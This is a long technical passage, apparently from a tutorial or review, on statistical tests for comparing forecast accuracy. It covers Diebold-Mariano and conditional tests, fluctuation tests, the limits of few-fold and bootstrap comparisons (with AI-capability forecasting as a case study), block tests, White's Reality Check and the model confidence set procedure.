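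Zhu and Timmermann show that this hypothesis is hard to satisfy under squared error. The loss differential equals (f₂ − f₁)(2y − f₁ − f₂). Because the forecasts are already known, its expected value is zero only if they are identical or the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. If the forecasts contain estimation errors, the true process would have to depend on those errors for the hypothesis to hold. Zhu and Timmermann conclude that it cannot hold for methods that estimate their coefficients from a rolling window.

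McCracken (2020) found an exception in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power*. If each new value equals half the average of the latest R values plus noise, its expected value is always halfway between a forecast of zero and the R-period average. The hypothesis can therefore hold, but McCracken considers such examples strange and very unlikely in economic data. Suppose Morgan Stanley, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs all forecast inflation. All three could easily be equally accurate on average, but Morgan Stanley can't be equal in conditional accuracy to both of the others unless those two always make identical forecasts.

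When a hypothesis is almost certainly false, a test of it needs high power to be informative. McCracken found that power was mostly poor. When the length of the rolling window made the hypothesis false, the simpler version of the test generally detected this in well under 25% of samples unless there were 1,000 forecasts.

### Should researchers hold out data to compare models?

Diebold objects to any use of out-of-sample tests to compare models. Someone who has the models and the data can compare the models on the full sample, and holding back part of it wastes information. For two nested linear models with normally distributed errors, if the larger model is correct, the most powerful test is the classical F-test, which uses the residuals from the full sample. Bayesian model comparison also uses all the data.

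A larger model always fits the data it was estimated on at least as well as a smaller one nested in it, but Diebold argues we can correct for this without a test period. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) in effect multiplies the mean squared error in the full sample by e^(2k/T), where k is the number of coefficients and T the number of observations. The Schwarz criterion (SIC) multiplies it by T^(k/T), a larger penalty in all but very small samples. With 100 observations, a model with five coefficients must have a mean squared error at least 5.8% lower than a model with two to score better under AIC, and 12.9% lower under SIC.

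In a large enough sample, choosing the model with the lowest out-of-sample loss would find the true model if it is among the candidates, but so would SIC, which is easier to calculate. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* shows that, in large samples, an out-of-sample test with an expanding window is equivalent to one based on Wald statistics, the statistics used in ordinary regression tests of coefficients. This is a further reason to doubt that held-out forecasts provide a separate kind of evidence.

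Giacomini and White agree that an in-sample test makes better use of the data if relationships are stable and the question is about true parameter values. But they argue that economic relationships change, because governments change laws, firms adopt new technology and statistical agencies revise their definitions. A model can fit the whole record well on average and still have forecast poorly whenever a relationship shifted. They also want to know a method's real-time accuracy, including the effect of estimation error, which the hypothesis about true parameter values ignores.

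Another reply concerns researchers who try many specifications. Giacomini and White quote Clive Granger's warning that a model found this way may fit well in the sample but often forecasts poorly outside it. Diebold answers that out-of-sample tests also let researchers try different dates for splitting the data, and that no method is immune to such searching in a finite sample. Zhu and Timmermann write that out-of-sample comparisons can have much less power than full-sample tests but are less prone to data-mining bias. The protection is strongest when the test data arrive after the researcher has settled on the models, because the researcher could not have used those data to choose them.

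Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, raises a different objection, that forecasters need to choose a model and a significance test often fails to pick one. In simulations with 100 observations for estimation and ten forecasts, the Diebold-Mariano test failed to separate two simple models in roughly 90% of cases. Ten forecasts are very few, so this partly reflects low power. Kunst found that information criteria such as AIC were better at identifying the true model, but that out-of-sample losses could be better at identifying the one with the most accurate forecasts. These results support Diebold on identifying the true model, but give less support to the idea that full-sample methods are also best for choosing a forecast.

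Diebold does think out-of-sample comparisons are useful for studying when and why one model did better, for example in recessions. Comparisons made for this purpose should use the data as first published.

### When the better model changes

Suppose model A's expected loss is lower than model B's by 1 in the first 200 periods and higher by 1 in the next 200. The Diebold-Mariano test would not detect this reversal, because the average loss differential over all 400 periods is about zero.

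Giacomini and Rossi designed the fluctuation test in 2010 to detect such changes. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024) describe it in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*. The evaluator chooses a window of k periods, such as 30% of the record, and moves it through the data one period at a time. At each position, the statistic is

√k × (average differential in the window) / σ̂,

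where σ̂² is the long-run variance estimated from the whole record. The test uses the largest absolute value. With a 30% window, the critical value at the 5% level is 3.01 instead of 1.96, because the largest of many statistics is likely to be far from zero even if the models are always equally good.

In the example, the window has 120 periods. If the differential also contains independent noise with a variance of 4, the shift in the mean raises the estimated long-run variance to about 7 with a bandwidth of 3. The statistic is then about −1 × √120/√7 = −4.1 for windows in the first half and 4.1 for windows in the second. Both values are significant, and a plot of the statistic shows roughly when the change happened. In Giacomini and Rossi's simulations, a window of 10% of the record led to too many false rejections, while longer windows had less power to detect instability.

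The fluctuation test describes past performance, but someone choosing a forecast for next month also needs to know whether relative performance is predictable. Giacomini and White's conditional test can help with this. For one-step forecasts, the evaluator regresses the loss differential on variables known in advance, such as a recession indicator or the previous differential. If the differential has constant variance, the test statistic is the number of forecasts times the regression's R² (calculated without subtracting the mean), and its distribution is approximately chi-squared.

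In the example, the differential has a variance of about 5 and a first autocovariance of about 1, so the coefficient on its previous value is 0.2. R² is 0.04 and the statistic is about 16, well above the 5% critical value of 5.99 for a constant and one variable. After a differential of 3, the regression predicts 0.6 for the next period, and Giacomini and White's decision rule would choose model B. With such a small R², the rule will often be wrong in individual periods.

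The choice of variables determines what the test can detect. With a recession indicator, the test won't detect a change in performance unrelated to recessions, and adding many irrelevant variables reduces its power.

### Instability that lasts only a few periods

A crisis may last only two or three quarters, which is too short for the fluctuation test. Iacone and colleagues show that one very large loss differential can hide a difference that was clear without it. If 79 differentials have an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the Diebold-Mariano statistic is −8.9. Adding one differential of −1,000 changes the average to −13.5 but raises its standard error from 0.11 to 12.4. The statistic is then −1.1, although the extra period favours the same forecaster as the others. As that differential gets larger in magnitude, the statistic approaches −1 and can never be significant.

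Iacone and colleagues simulated two forecasters who each observe a useful predictor with some noise and estimate its coefficient from the latest 20 periods. Each of the 10,000 samples had 80 forecasts. They first gave both forecasters equally noisy information, then increased the variance of the second forecaster's noise for all 80 periods, for the last 20 or for only the last one.

They also included two other tests. The S test, which Donald Andrews proposed in 2003, requires a known date for the possible change. It checks whether the differential at that date is unusually far from its average compared with the other periods. The MAX procedure needs only a range of dates, and signals a change if the largest squared differential in the whole record falls in that range. The table gives the rejection rates.

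| Change in the second forecaster's noise variance | Diebold-Mariano | Fluctuation | S test | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 4 times as large in all periods | 100% | 98.6% | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| 4 times as large in the last 20 | 54.7% | 88.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 4 times as large in the last one | 4.7% | 3.4% | 42.6% | 33.5% |
| 8 times as large in the last one | 3.4% | 2.1% | 67.2% | 60.9% |

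Each test works best for changes of a particular length. The S test and MAX detect only periods that differ from the rest, so they can't identify a forecaster who is always worse. For a change in a single period, the other two tests reject less often as the change gets larger.

Iacone and colleagues found the same effect in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They compared the survey's forecasts of current-quarter growth in nominal US output with a forecast of zero growth. The zero-growth forecast should be easy to beat because it ignores both inflation and normal economic growth.

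| | 2000 to 2019 | 2000 to third quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey's root mean squared error | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Zero forecast's root mean squared error | 1.66 | 3.77 |
| Diebold-Mariano statistic (critical value 2.03) | −7.27 | −1.92 |
| Largest fluctuation statistic in the survey's favour (critical value 3.01) | −5.83 | −2.49 |

The survey followed the collapse and recovery of 2020 much better than the zero forecast did, so adding those three quarters increased its relative advantage. Yet both tests, which had clearly rejected without those quarters, no longer rejected with them. MAX detected the change, because the largest absolute differential was 96.8 in 2020, compared with 6.0 in the previous 20 years. Two versions of the S test also detected it, but the version Andrews recommended did not. That version estimates the dependence between periods from the whole record, including the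 crisis, so the shock distorts the estimate.

Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving brief periods of extreme instability out of the main test. This is reasonable for 2020, because we know the cause and dates of the instability independently of the forecasts. Choosing which quarters to exclude after looking at the losses would be another way to search for a preferred result. Researchers should also report the excluded losses separately, because a crisis may be when users most need an accurate forecast. However, three quarters from one pandemic are little evidence about which forecaster would do better in the next crisis.

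## What can a ranking from a few folds tell?

Researchers who forecast AI progress have very short records on which to test their methods. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods for predicting language models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They had 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date, divided them into four groups of about equal size and used an expanding window with three folds. In the first fold, they fitted each method to the oldest group and scored it on the second-oldest. In the last fold, they fitted it to the three oldest groups and scored it on the newest.

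Each method predicts a model's benchmark score from either its release date or the amount of computation used to train it. Two of the methods predict the score directly. The other four first predict a general measure of capability, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. That measure is either the Elo rating, which reflects how often people prefer a model's answers to those of other models, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the variation between models.

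Pimpale and colleagues first tested the conversion alone. They took the actual value of each predictor for every model in the test groups and checked how well it predicted the benchmark scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Predictor | Root mean squared error, all test models |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Computation | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

They then tested the six full methods, but only on frontier models, which are roughly the best models so far.

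| Intermediate step | Starting from computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date ranks last in the first table, but the two best methods in the second table start from it. These results are compatible because the first table includes weak and strong models from the same month, which release date can't distinguish, while the second covers only frontier models.

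The leading method has an error of 0.082 and the runner-up 0.095, but this gap is based on very few models. Pimpale and colleagues ignored any split without a frontier model, and warned that the errors were likely to be noisier because they had far fewer data points. Based on the release dates and scores in their data, only four models in the test groups matched or beat the best earlier score on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On the MUSR benchmark, no model in the last two groups did, so at most one of the three folds can count.

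Readers can't judge the gap without knowing how much it varied from fold to fold. The paper shows the full methods' errors by fold only for MMLU-Pro, in a bar chart, and the charts in its appendix cover only the capability measures. The ranking therefore shows which method did best on these models, but not whether it would do best on others.

Pimpale and colleagues also conclude that release date is a better starting point than computation. In the second table, the average error is 0.101 for release date and 0.140 for computation, but 86% of that difference comes from the row for Elo ratings. Without an intermediate step, computation does slightly better than release date. The two columns may also cover different models, since a model can be on the frontier for its date but not for its computation.

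### The arithmetic for independent folds

Suppose the folds were independent, and one method's advantage over another varied normally around the same expected value in each. The 95% confidence interval for that expected value would extend

t × s / √k

on either side of the average, where k is the number of folds, s is the standard deviation of the fold differences and t is the critical value with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With three folds, t is 4.30 and the half-width is 2.48 standard deviations.

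For example, if one method's error is lower by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 in three folds, the average advantage is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.005 to 0.045 and the p-value is 0.07, although the method won every fold. If the gap of 0.013 between the two leading methods is also an average over three folds, the standard deviation of the fold differences would have to be about 0.005 or less for the gap to be significant. Differences of 0.008, 0.013 and 0.018 would be just significant. Such steady differences would be surprising when a fold may contain only one or two frontier models.

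The next table shows how slowly the evidence builds up. The last two columns assume that one method really is better by half a standard deviation of the fold differences.

| Folds | Half-width of 95% interval, in standard deviations | Smallest two-sided p-value of a sign test | Better method ranks second | t-test detects the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.25 | 19% | 8% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.06 | 13% | 14% |
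| 10 | 0.72 | 0.002 | 6% | 29% |
| 34 | 0.35 | below 0.001 | 0.2% | 80% |

Going from three folds to ten cuts the half-width by 71%. It would fall by only 45% if the critical value stayed the same, but the critical value also falls, because it has to be very large when the standard deviation is estimated from three numbers.

Winning every fold is also weak evidence when there are so few. If two methods are equally good, each has a 1/8 chance of winning all three folds, so one of them will do so 25% of the time. A two-sided sign test needs at least six folds to reach the 5% level. With six, the chance that one method wins them all is 3%.

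A ranking from three folds still contains some information. In the example with a true advantage of half a standard deviation, the better method comes first 81% of the time. Someone who must choose between the two methods and has no other reason to prefer either should pick the winner. But the evidence is too weak to claim that the winner is better. A non-significant result is also almost no evidence that the methods are equally good, because the test would detect a real difference only 8% of the time.

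### Why folds are not independent

The folds in an expanding window share training data. The oldest group of models is in the training data of every fold, so an unusual model in that group affects all three fitted curves. The second-oldest group is the test data in the first fold and part of the training data in the next two.

The three test periods in Pimpale and colleagues' data are also close together, all falling between January and September 2024. A method that does well because of some feature of that year, such as how developers were training their models, may do well in all three folds but not later.

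Finally, a single event can affect many forecasts at once. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a forecaster in 2023 who faces many questions about US politics in 2025 and thinks each party has an even chance of winning the presidency. If the forecaster bets everything on one party, the answers will be either all excellent or all terrible. Suppose 100 questions depend entirely on the election. A forecaster who gives 50% for each has a Brier score of 0.25, while the gambler scores either 0 or 1, with an expected score of 0.5. Half the time, the gambler wins on all 100 questions despite having the worse expected score. A test that treated the questions as independent would then find overwhelming evidence that the gambler is the better forecaster.

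Comparing two methods on the same folds removes a shock that raises both losses equally, but some of it remains if one method reacts more strongly than the other. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, give a formula that shows how much this matters. If every pair of folds has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference is

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k],

where s² is now the true variance of a fold difference. The usual estimate is too low because the sample variance measures only how much the folds differ from each other. On average it equals (1 − ρ)s², and dividing by k makes no allowance for what the folds have in common. For normally distributed differences, an ordinary t-test at the 5% level would then reject a true hypothesis at these rates:

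| Correlation between folds | 3 folds | 10 folds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 51% |

Adding folds makes the test less reliable if the correlation stays the same, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the true one levels off. With a correlation of 0.3, the true standard error of the average can't fall below 0.55 times the standard deviation of the fold differences, however many folds there are. Correlations between distant periods are usually weaker than this formula assumes, so a longer record does help, but cutting the same record into more pieces doesn't.

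Researchers nevertheless often use the formula for independent folds. *When Prices Double in a Week* (2026), which forecasts vegetable prices, reports 95% intervals from five expanding-window folds, using the t-distribution and the standard deviation of the fold results divided by √5. The intervals allow for the small number of folds but not for their dependence. The paper caps the upper limits for R² at 1, its maximum possible value.

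### Can the variance be estimated at all?

In ordinary K-fold cross-validation, the evaluator splits the data at random into K parts and tests the model on each part in turn after training it on the rest. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula based on the resulting errors gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of their average for every distribution.

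Suppose there are n observations in folds of size m. The variance of the average error is

σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n.

Here σ² is the variance of one error, ω is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. An unbiased estimator has to give these three quantities the weights 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. But the expected value of any estimator built from products of errors also includes μ², the square of the expected error, multiplied by the sum of the weights. To remove μ², the weights would have to add up to 0.

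The squared average error, for instance, has the right weights, but its expected value is the variance plus μ². Separating the variance from μ² would require a second, independent average. Bengio and Grandvalet point out that repeating the cross-validation with different random splits doesn't provide one, because every repetition uses the same data.

In their experiments with linear regression, the covariance between folds contributed a great deal to the total variance in small samples. When the data contained outliers, it contributed about as much as σ² even in larger samples. Ignoring this covariance could cause an error about as large as the variance itself.

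The theorem covers independent observations and methods that ignore the order of the data, so it does not strictly apply to forecasting. But time order only makes the problem harder. With random folds, one number, γ, describes the dependence between any two folds. In an expanding window, the covariance between the first and second folds may differ from that between the second and third, so an evaluator needs an additional assumption, such as that the dependence fades over time.

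### Corrections for random splits

Nadeau and Bengio proposed a simple correction for comparisons based on J random splits, each with n₁ observations for training and n₂ for testing. Instead of dividing the sample variance of the J results by J, the evaluator multiplies it by

1/J + n₂/n₁.

With ten splits that use 90% of the data for training, this sum is 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21, so the standard error is 1.45 times the usual one. In simulations with 300 images of letters, they compared two classification methods using 15 splits, with five times as much training data as test data. The correction doubles the standard error in that case. The uncorrected test rejected a true hypothesis far too often, which they call a "ridiculously high size". The corrected test rejected it about as often as it should, or slightly less often.

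The correction assumes that two splits are correlated only because some observations appear in both test sets. With random splits, that correlation is n₂/(n₁ + n₂). In an expanding window, no observation is in two test sets, so the same reasoning would give a correlation of zero, although shared training data and neighbouring periods make the folds dependent. The ratio n₂/n₁ in the formula also changes from fold to fold. With four equal groups, it is 1 in the first fold, 1/2 in the second and 1/3 in the third. Depending on which value we use, the correction multiplies the standard error by between 1.4 and 2. The correction can be a rough check on whether a result is fragile, but no theory supports it here.

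Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that ordinary intervals can fail badly even with independent data. They simulated 90 observations with 1,000 possible predictors, of which only four mattered. Intervals from ten-fold cross-validation that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended coverage. They propose nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation inside the training data to estimate how far its results typically are from the error on held-out data. Its intervals had approximately correct coverage in many examples, but it also relies on random folds of independent data.

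Bates and colleagues also prove that, for linear regression by least squares, the cross-validation estimate is closer to the average error of models fitted to other samples from the same source than to the error of the final model, which is fitted to all the data. With normally distributed noise and given values of the predictors, the estimate is independent of the final model's error, because the estimate is calculated from the residuals, which are independent of the estimated coefficients that determine the final model's error.

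A comparison across folds is therefore better evidence about methods than about particular fitted models. In an expanding window, it averages each method's results over different amounts of training data. Pimpale and colleagues fit each method to nine or ten models in the first fold, but use all the available data for the final forecasts. A simple method may do best in the early folds because it needs less data, then lose its advantage as more data become available. The trend across folds can hint at this, although three folds are too few to establish a trend.

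### Six benchmarks in three folds are not 18 observations

With six benchmarks and three folds, there are up to 18 differences between two methods, but all six benchmarks in a fold test the same language models. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single component explains most of the variation across benchmarks. A model that does better than forecast on one benchmark is therefore likely to do so on the others. Treating the differences as independent would reduce the half-width of the 95% interval from 2.48 to 0.50 standard deviations, which is probably too narrow.

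If the differences for any two benchmarks in the same fold have correlation r, and the folds are independent, 18 differences contain as much information about the average as

18 / (1 + 5r)

independent ones. This is 5.1 if r is 0.5, 3.6 if it is 0.8, and 3 if it is 1. Dependence between the folds lowers these numbers further.

The same problem arises whenever researchers pool related series to make up for a short record. In *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series*, Shang and Jiménez-Varón (2026) forecast death rates for men and women in Japan's 47 prefectures. They have 94 series but only 49 years of data, and they acknowledge that the COVID-19 years from 2020 to 2023 may have been a shock to mortality patterns. If the loss differentials of any two of these series had a correlation of 0.3 within a given year, averaging all 94 would be as precise as averaging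 3.3 independent series, or two if the correlation were 0.5.

Pooling helps more when the series are unrelated. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) compares methods for calculating prediction intervals on nine public series, including the flow of the Nile and German electricity data, with four forecast origins each. It reports two confidence intervals for each average difference between methods. The first comes from resampling the 36 origins as if they were independent, which makes it too narrow, according to the paper. The second comes from resampling the nine series and then the origins within each chosen series, which keeps the dependence between origins but leaves only nine separate units.

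Resampling whole series works if the series are unrelated to each other. If they all experience the same shocks, as the prefectures do, the evaluator should first average the differences over all series in each period and then treat the periods as the observations. Pimpale and colleagues' comparison would then have three observations.

### Why resampling three folds fails

The bootstrap can't make up for having few folds. Drawing three folds with replacement gives 3³ = 27 equally likely ordered samples. Six contain all three folds, 18 contain one fold twice and another once, and three contain the same fold three times. One resample in nine therefore has data from only one fold.

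In the earlier example, with advantages of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the lowest possible average in a resample is 0.01 and the highest is 0.03. Each has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. Since this exceeds 2.5%, the middle 95% of the averages runs from the lowest fold advantage to the highest, 0.01 to 0.03. The t-interval was wider, from −0.005 to 0.045.

A 95% bootstrap interval from three folds excludes zero whenever one method wins all three. If the two methods are equally good and the folds are independent, this happens 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Drawing 10,000 resamples instead of 27 only estimates the same probabilities more precisely.

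### Scoring every forecast origin

An evaluator can often get more information from the same record by moving the forecast origin forward one period at a time. With 60 months of sales and a first training window of 36 months, yearly folds give only two averages, while monthly origins give 24 one-step loss differentials. The evaluator can then apply the Diebold-Mariano test, whose standard error allows for dependence between neighbouring months. The R package *conformalForecast* (2026) includes a function that moves the origin this way, with an expanding or rolling window, and stores the errors for every horizon.

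Extra origins help less at long horizons. The same 60 months allow 13 forecasts twelve months ahead, but their errors overlap so much that they may contain little more information than one or two separate forecasts. Extra origins also don't add new outcomes. Even if Pimpale and colleagues had refitted their methods after every new language model, the test groups would still have contained only four MMLU-Pro frontier models. Better evidence would require a longer history or waiting for new models.

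### Averaging over blocks

Once there is a loss differential for every period, a simple alternative to estimating the long-run variance is the block test that Zhu and Timmermann used, an ordinary t-test on block averages. Ibragimov and Müller proposed it in 2010. For q consecutive blocks of equal length, the statistic is

t = (mean of the block averages) / (s_q/√q),

where s_q is the standard deviation of the block averages. The critical value comes from the t-distribution with q − 1 degrees of freedom.

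Averaging the eight differentials for models A and B two at a time gives block averages of −1, −1, −1.5 and −0.5. These four averages have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so the statistic is −1/(0.41/2) = −4.9. With three degrees of freedom, the critical value is 3.18 and the p-value is 0.016, compared with 0.007 for the eight separate differentials.

If dependence fades over time, block averages are closer to independent than single periods, because only the observations near a boundary are strongly related to those in the next block. Blocks should therefore be much longer than the forecast horizon, and two periods would be too short for most real data. A t-test on three folds is the same procedure with q = 3. It can be valid if the folds are long and dependence fades quickly, but it has very little power.

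Shin and Schor tested several numbers of blocks in their simulations. The next table gives the results for their main design, with power measured as before.

| Version | Critical value | False rejections, 75 forecasts, h = 12 | Power, 75 forecasts, h = 1 | Power, 1,000 forecasts, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks | 12.71 | 4.6% | 8.5% | 19.4% |
| 5 blocks | 2.78 | 4.5% | 12.4% | 56.8% |
| 10 blocks | 2.26 | 6.2% | 11.9% | 70.9% |
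| Equal-weighted cosine | depends on sample size | 4.5% | 12.1% | 81.2% |

With 75 forecasts, five or ten blocks did about as well as the cosine version of the Diebold-Mariano test, but using only a few blocks with 1,000 forecasts wasted much of the information. The block test can also reject too often. In Shin and Schor's second design, five blocks led to false rejections in 9.6% of samples with 1,000 one-step forecasts.

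Splitting the survey forecasts of output growth from 2007 to 2016 into five blocks of eight quarters gives a statistic of 2.15, below the critical value of 2.78. Like the fixed-smoothing tests, the block test therefore cannot reject equal accuracy from these 40 quarters.

### Reporting and planning the comparison

Publishing the result for each fold takes almost no effort. For the two leading methods of Pimpale and colleagues, a table with six rows and three columns would show every difference between the two, the number of frontier models used to calculate it, and which cells have no such models. Readers could then see whether the leader won consistently or led only because of one benchmark in one fold.

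Evaluators can also decide in advance which methods to compare and which loss, splits and rules for leaving out data to use. Six methods form 15 pairs, and a researcher who looks for the most convincing gap among them will find one by chance more often than a single test allows for. The model confidence set is one way to account for this. Moving a split boundary by a few weeks can also change the results by putting an influential model into a different fold.

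*Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* is a good example of how to report later changes. It lists the experiments in its first version separately from those its authors added after reviews, when they already knew the earlier results. Their records did not show whether they had chosen one rule before or after seeing a particular result, so they labelled it as chosen afterwards.

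When more data are not available, a forecaster can choose between nearly tied models on practical grounds. Pimpale and colleagues used the runner-up for their final forecasts because nearly all public frontier models have an Elo rating, but not all have the necessary benchmark scores. Their three folds gave little reason to expect that this would make the forecasts much less accurate, but could not rule it out.

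Some of the test periods lasted only two months, whereas the final forecasts extend about two years ahead. The method that is best over two months may not be best over two years, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about accuracy over longer periods. Adding more folds like these would not have shown which method is best over two years, because that requires folds with longer horizons.

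## How is a model confidence set built?

The six methods that Pimpale and colleagues compared form 15 pairs. Ten models form 45, and a hundred form 4,950. An evaluator who tests every pair separately will usually find some significant differences even if all the models are equally good. Corradi and Distaso (2010), in *Multiple forecast model evaluation*, calculate that 40 independent tests at the 5% level have an 87% chance of at least one false rejection. Pairwise tests are not independent, because each model appears in many pairs, but the chance of a false rejection still grows with the number of tests.

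The next table assumes that all the models are equally good, with independent and equally variable losses, and that the sample is large.

| Models | Pairs | Chance that at least one pairwise 5% test rejects | Critical value that would bring this chance back to 5% | Average distance of the lowest average loss below the truth, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 1.96 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 6 | 20% | 2.57 | 1.03 |
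| 10 | 45 | 63% | 3.16 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 4,950 | almost 100% | 4.30 | 2.51 |

The last column shows why the winner of a comparison tends to look better than it is. If ten models have uncorrelated losses and the same expected loss of 2.00, and each average has a standard error of 0.10, the lowest average will typically be about 1.85 and the highest about 2.15. That gap is 2.2 standard errors of the difference, and an ordinary test of the best model against the worst would falsely reject equal expected loss 63% of the time. If every pair of models has losses with a correlation of 0.9, the lowest average is typically only about 0.5 standard errors below the expected loss. The standard errors of the differences are also smaller, so the chance of a false rejection is still 63%.

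The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 45 pairs it raises the critical value to 3.26, slightly above the 3.16 in the table. It loses more power when many models make nearly the same forecasts, because it counts each pair as a separate chance of error.

Even with a correction, pairwise results may not produce a shortlist. Model A may be significantly better than C while B is not significantly different from either. The evaluator still has to decide whether B belongs with the best models.

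### Testing against a benchmark

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) introduced a test for researchers who try many models and want to know whether the best one is really better than a benchmark. The null hypothesis is that no model has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. The test statistic is the largest average advantage of any model over the benchmark. The test uses the bootstrap to estimate how large this maximum would typically be if no model were better, given how many models the researcher tried and how similar they are.

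White applied the Reality Check to forecasts of the S&P 500 stock index on 758 days from 1991 to 1994. He built 3,654 models, one for each set of three predictors that could be chosen from 29 indicators that traders use, such as recent trends. The benchmark predicted each day's return from the average of past returns. The model that best predicted whether the index would rise or fall was right on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. A test that treated this model as the only one gave a p-value of 0.0036, but the Reality Check gave 0.20.

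A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied 0.0036 by 3,654 and given a p-value of 1, the maximum. The Reality Check's p-value is much lower because many of the models share predictors and make similar forecasts, so together they have far fewer than 3,654 independent chances to do well by luck.

The Reality Check loses power when a researcher adds poor models, because it calculates the p-value as if every model were exactly as good as the benchmark. Suppose one model beats the benchmark by 2 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.02. Adding 19 models that are far worse than the benchmark would raise the p-value to 0.37, if all 20 models' differences from the benchmark were independent and equally variable. Corradi and Distaso point out that enough poor models can reduce the test's power to zero.

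Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability is less sensitive to poor models. It divides each model's average advantage by its standard error, so the models with the noisiest losses don't dominate the maximum. It also practically ignores, when calculating the p-value, models that are worse than the benchmark by more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, where n is the number of observations. With 250 observations, this limit is 1.85 standard errors. The 19 poor models would then hardly matter, and the p-value would stay close to 0.02. Corradi and Distaso add that one can't show this test to be more powerful than the Reality Check in every case.

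Both tests check whether any model beats the benchmark. As Hansen and colleagues explain, a rejection shows that at least one does, but gives little guidance on which models are best. If the test does not reject, the benchmark may be the best model, but others may be just as good.

An evaluator could instead make each model the benchmark in turn and keep those that no other model significantly beats. To limit the overall error rate to 10% with ten models, each test would need a 1% level, which would greatly reduce its power. The model confidence set has no benchmark, but an evaluator interested in a particular one can check whether it is in the set.

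### The procedure

Write μᵢⱼ for the expected loss of model i minus that of model j. The set of best models is

M* = {i : μᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every other model j}.

If three models have expected losses of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.3, the set of best models contains the first two. This set depends on which models the evaluator compares, so a model can belong to it only because the comparison includes no better one.

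Hansen and colleagues estimate this set with a sequence of tests.

1. Start with all the models.
2. Test the hypothesis that all the remaining models have the same expected loss.
3. If the test rejects, remove the model that looks worst and return to step 2.
4. If the test does not reject, stop. The remaining models form the model confidence set, or MCS.

Every test uses the same significance level. A level of 10% produces a 90% MCS, and a level of 25% produces a 75% MCS, which is the same set or a smaller one. If only one model remains, the procedure stops because there is no other model to compare it with.

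The procedure doesn't require any of the models to be correct, and the "models" can also be surveys, trading rules or medical treatments. The resulting set is similar to a confidence interval in that its size depends on how informative the data are. If the data contain little information, the first test may not reject and all the models stay in the set, but if they contain a lot, the set may shrink to a single model.

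### Two ways to test whether all models are equal

The range statistic starts from the Diebold-Mariano statistic for every pair of remaining models,

tᵢⱼ = d̄ᵢⱼ / SE(d̄ᵢⱼ),

where d̄ᵢⱼ is the average loss of model i minus that of model j. The test statistic is the largest of these in absolute value,

T_R = max |tᵢⱼ|.

If the test rejects, the evaluator finds the pair with the largest statistic and removes the model with the higher average loss.

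The other test compares each model with the average of all the remaining models, including itself:

tᵢ = (L̄ᵢ − L̄) / SE(L̄ᵢ − L̄), and T_max = max tᵢ.

Here L̄ᵢ is the average loss of model i and L̄ is the mean of these averages. The test uses the maximum, which large negative values do not affect, because a model much better than average is not a candidate for removal. After a rejection, the evaluator removes the model with the largest tᵢ.

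Bauer used the distance from the average to compare forecasts of financial risk, and *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026) used the range statistic for the same purpose. When only two models remain, both tests are the same as a two-sided Diebold-Mariano test.

The range statistic takes more computation because it compares every pair of models. With 100 models, the first round takes 4,950 pairwise statistics, compared with 100 distances if each model is measured against the average. Removing models one at a time until one is left would take 166,650 pairwise statistics or 5,049 distances, and the bootstrap repeats the calculation for every resample.

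### An example with four models

Suppose four models have average losses of 2.00 (A), 2.08 (B), 2.22 (C) and 2.31 (D), and the difference between any two of these averages has a standard error of 0.10. The p-values below assume a large sample and the same correlation between every pair of models' losses.

| Remaining models | Range statistic | p-value | Distance statistic | p-value | Next to be removed |
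|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3.1 | 0.01 | 2.57 | 0.02 | D |
| A, B, C | 2.2 | 0.07 | 2.08 | 0.06 | C |
| A, B | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.42 | B |

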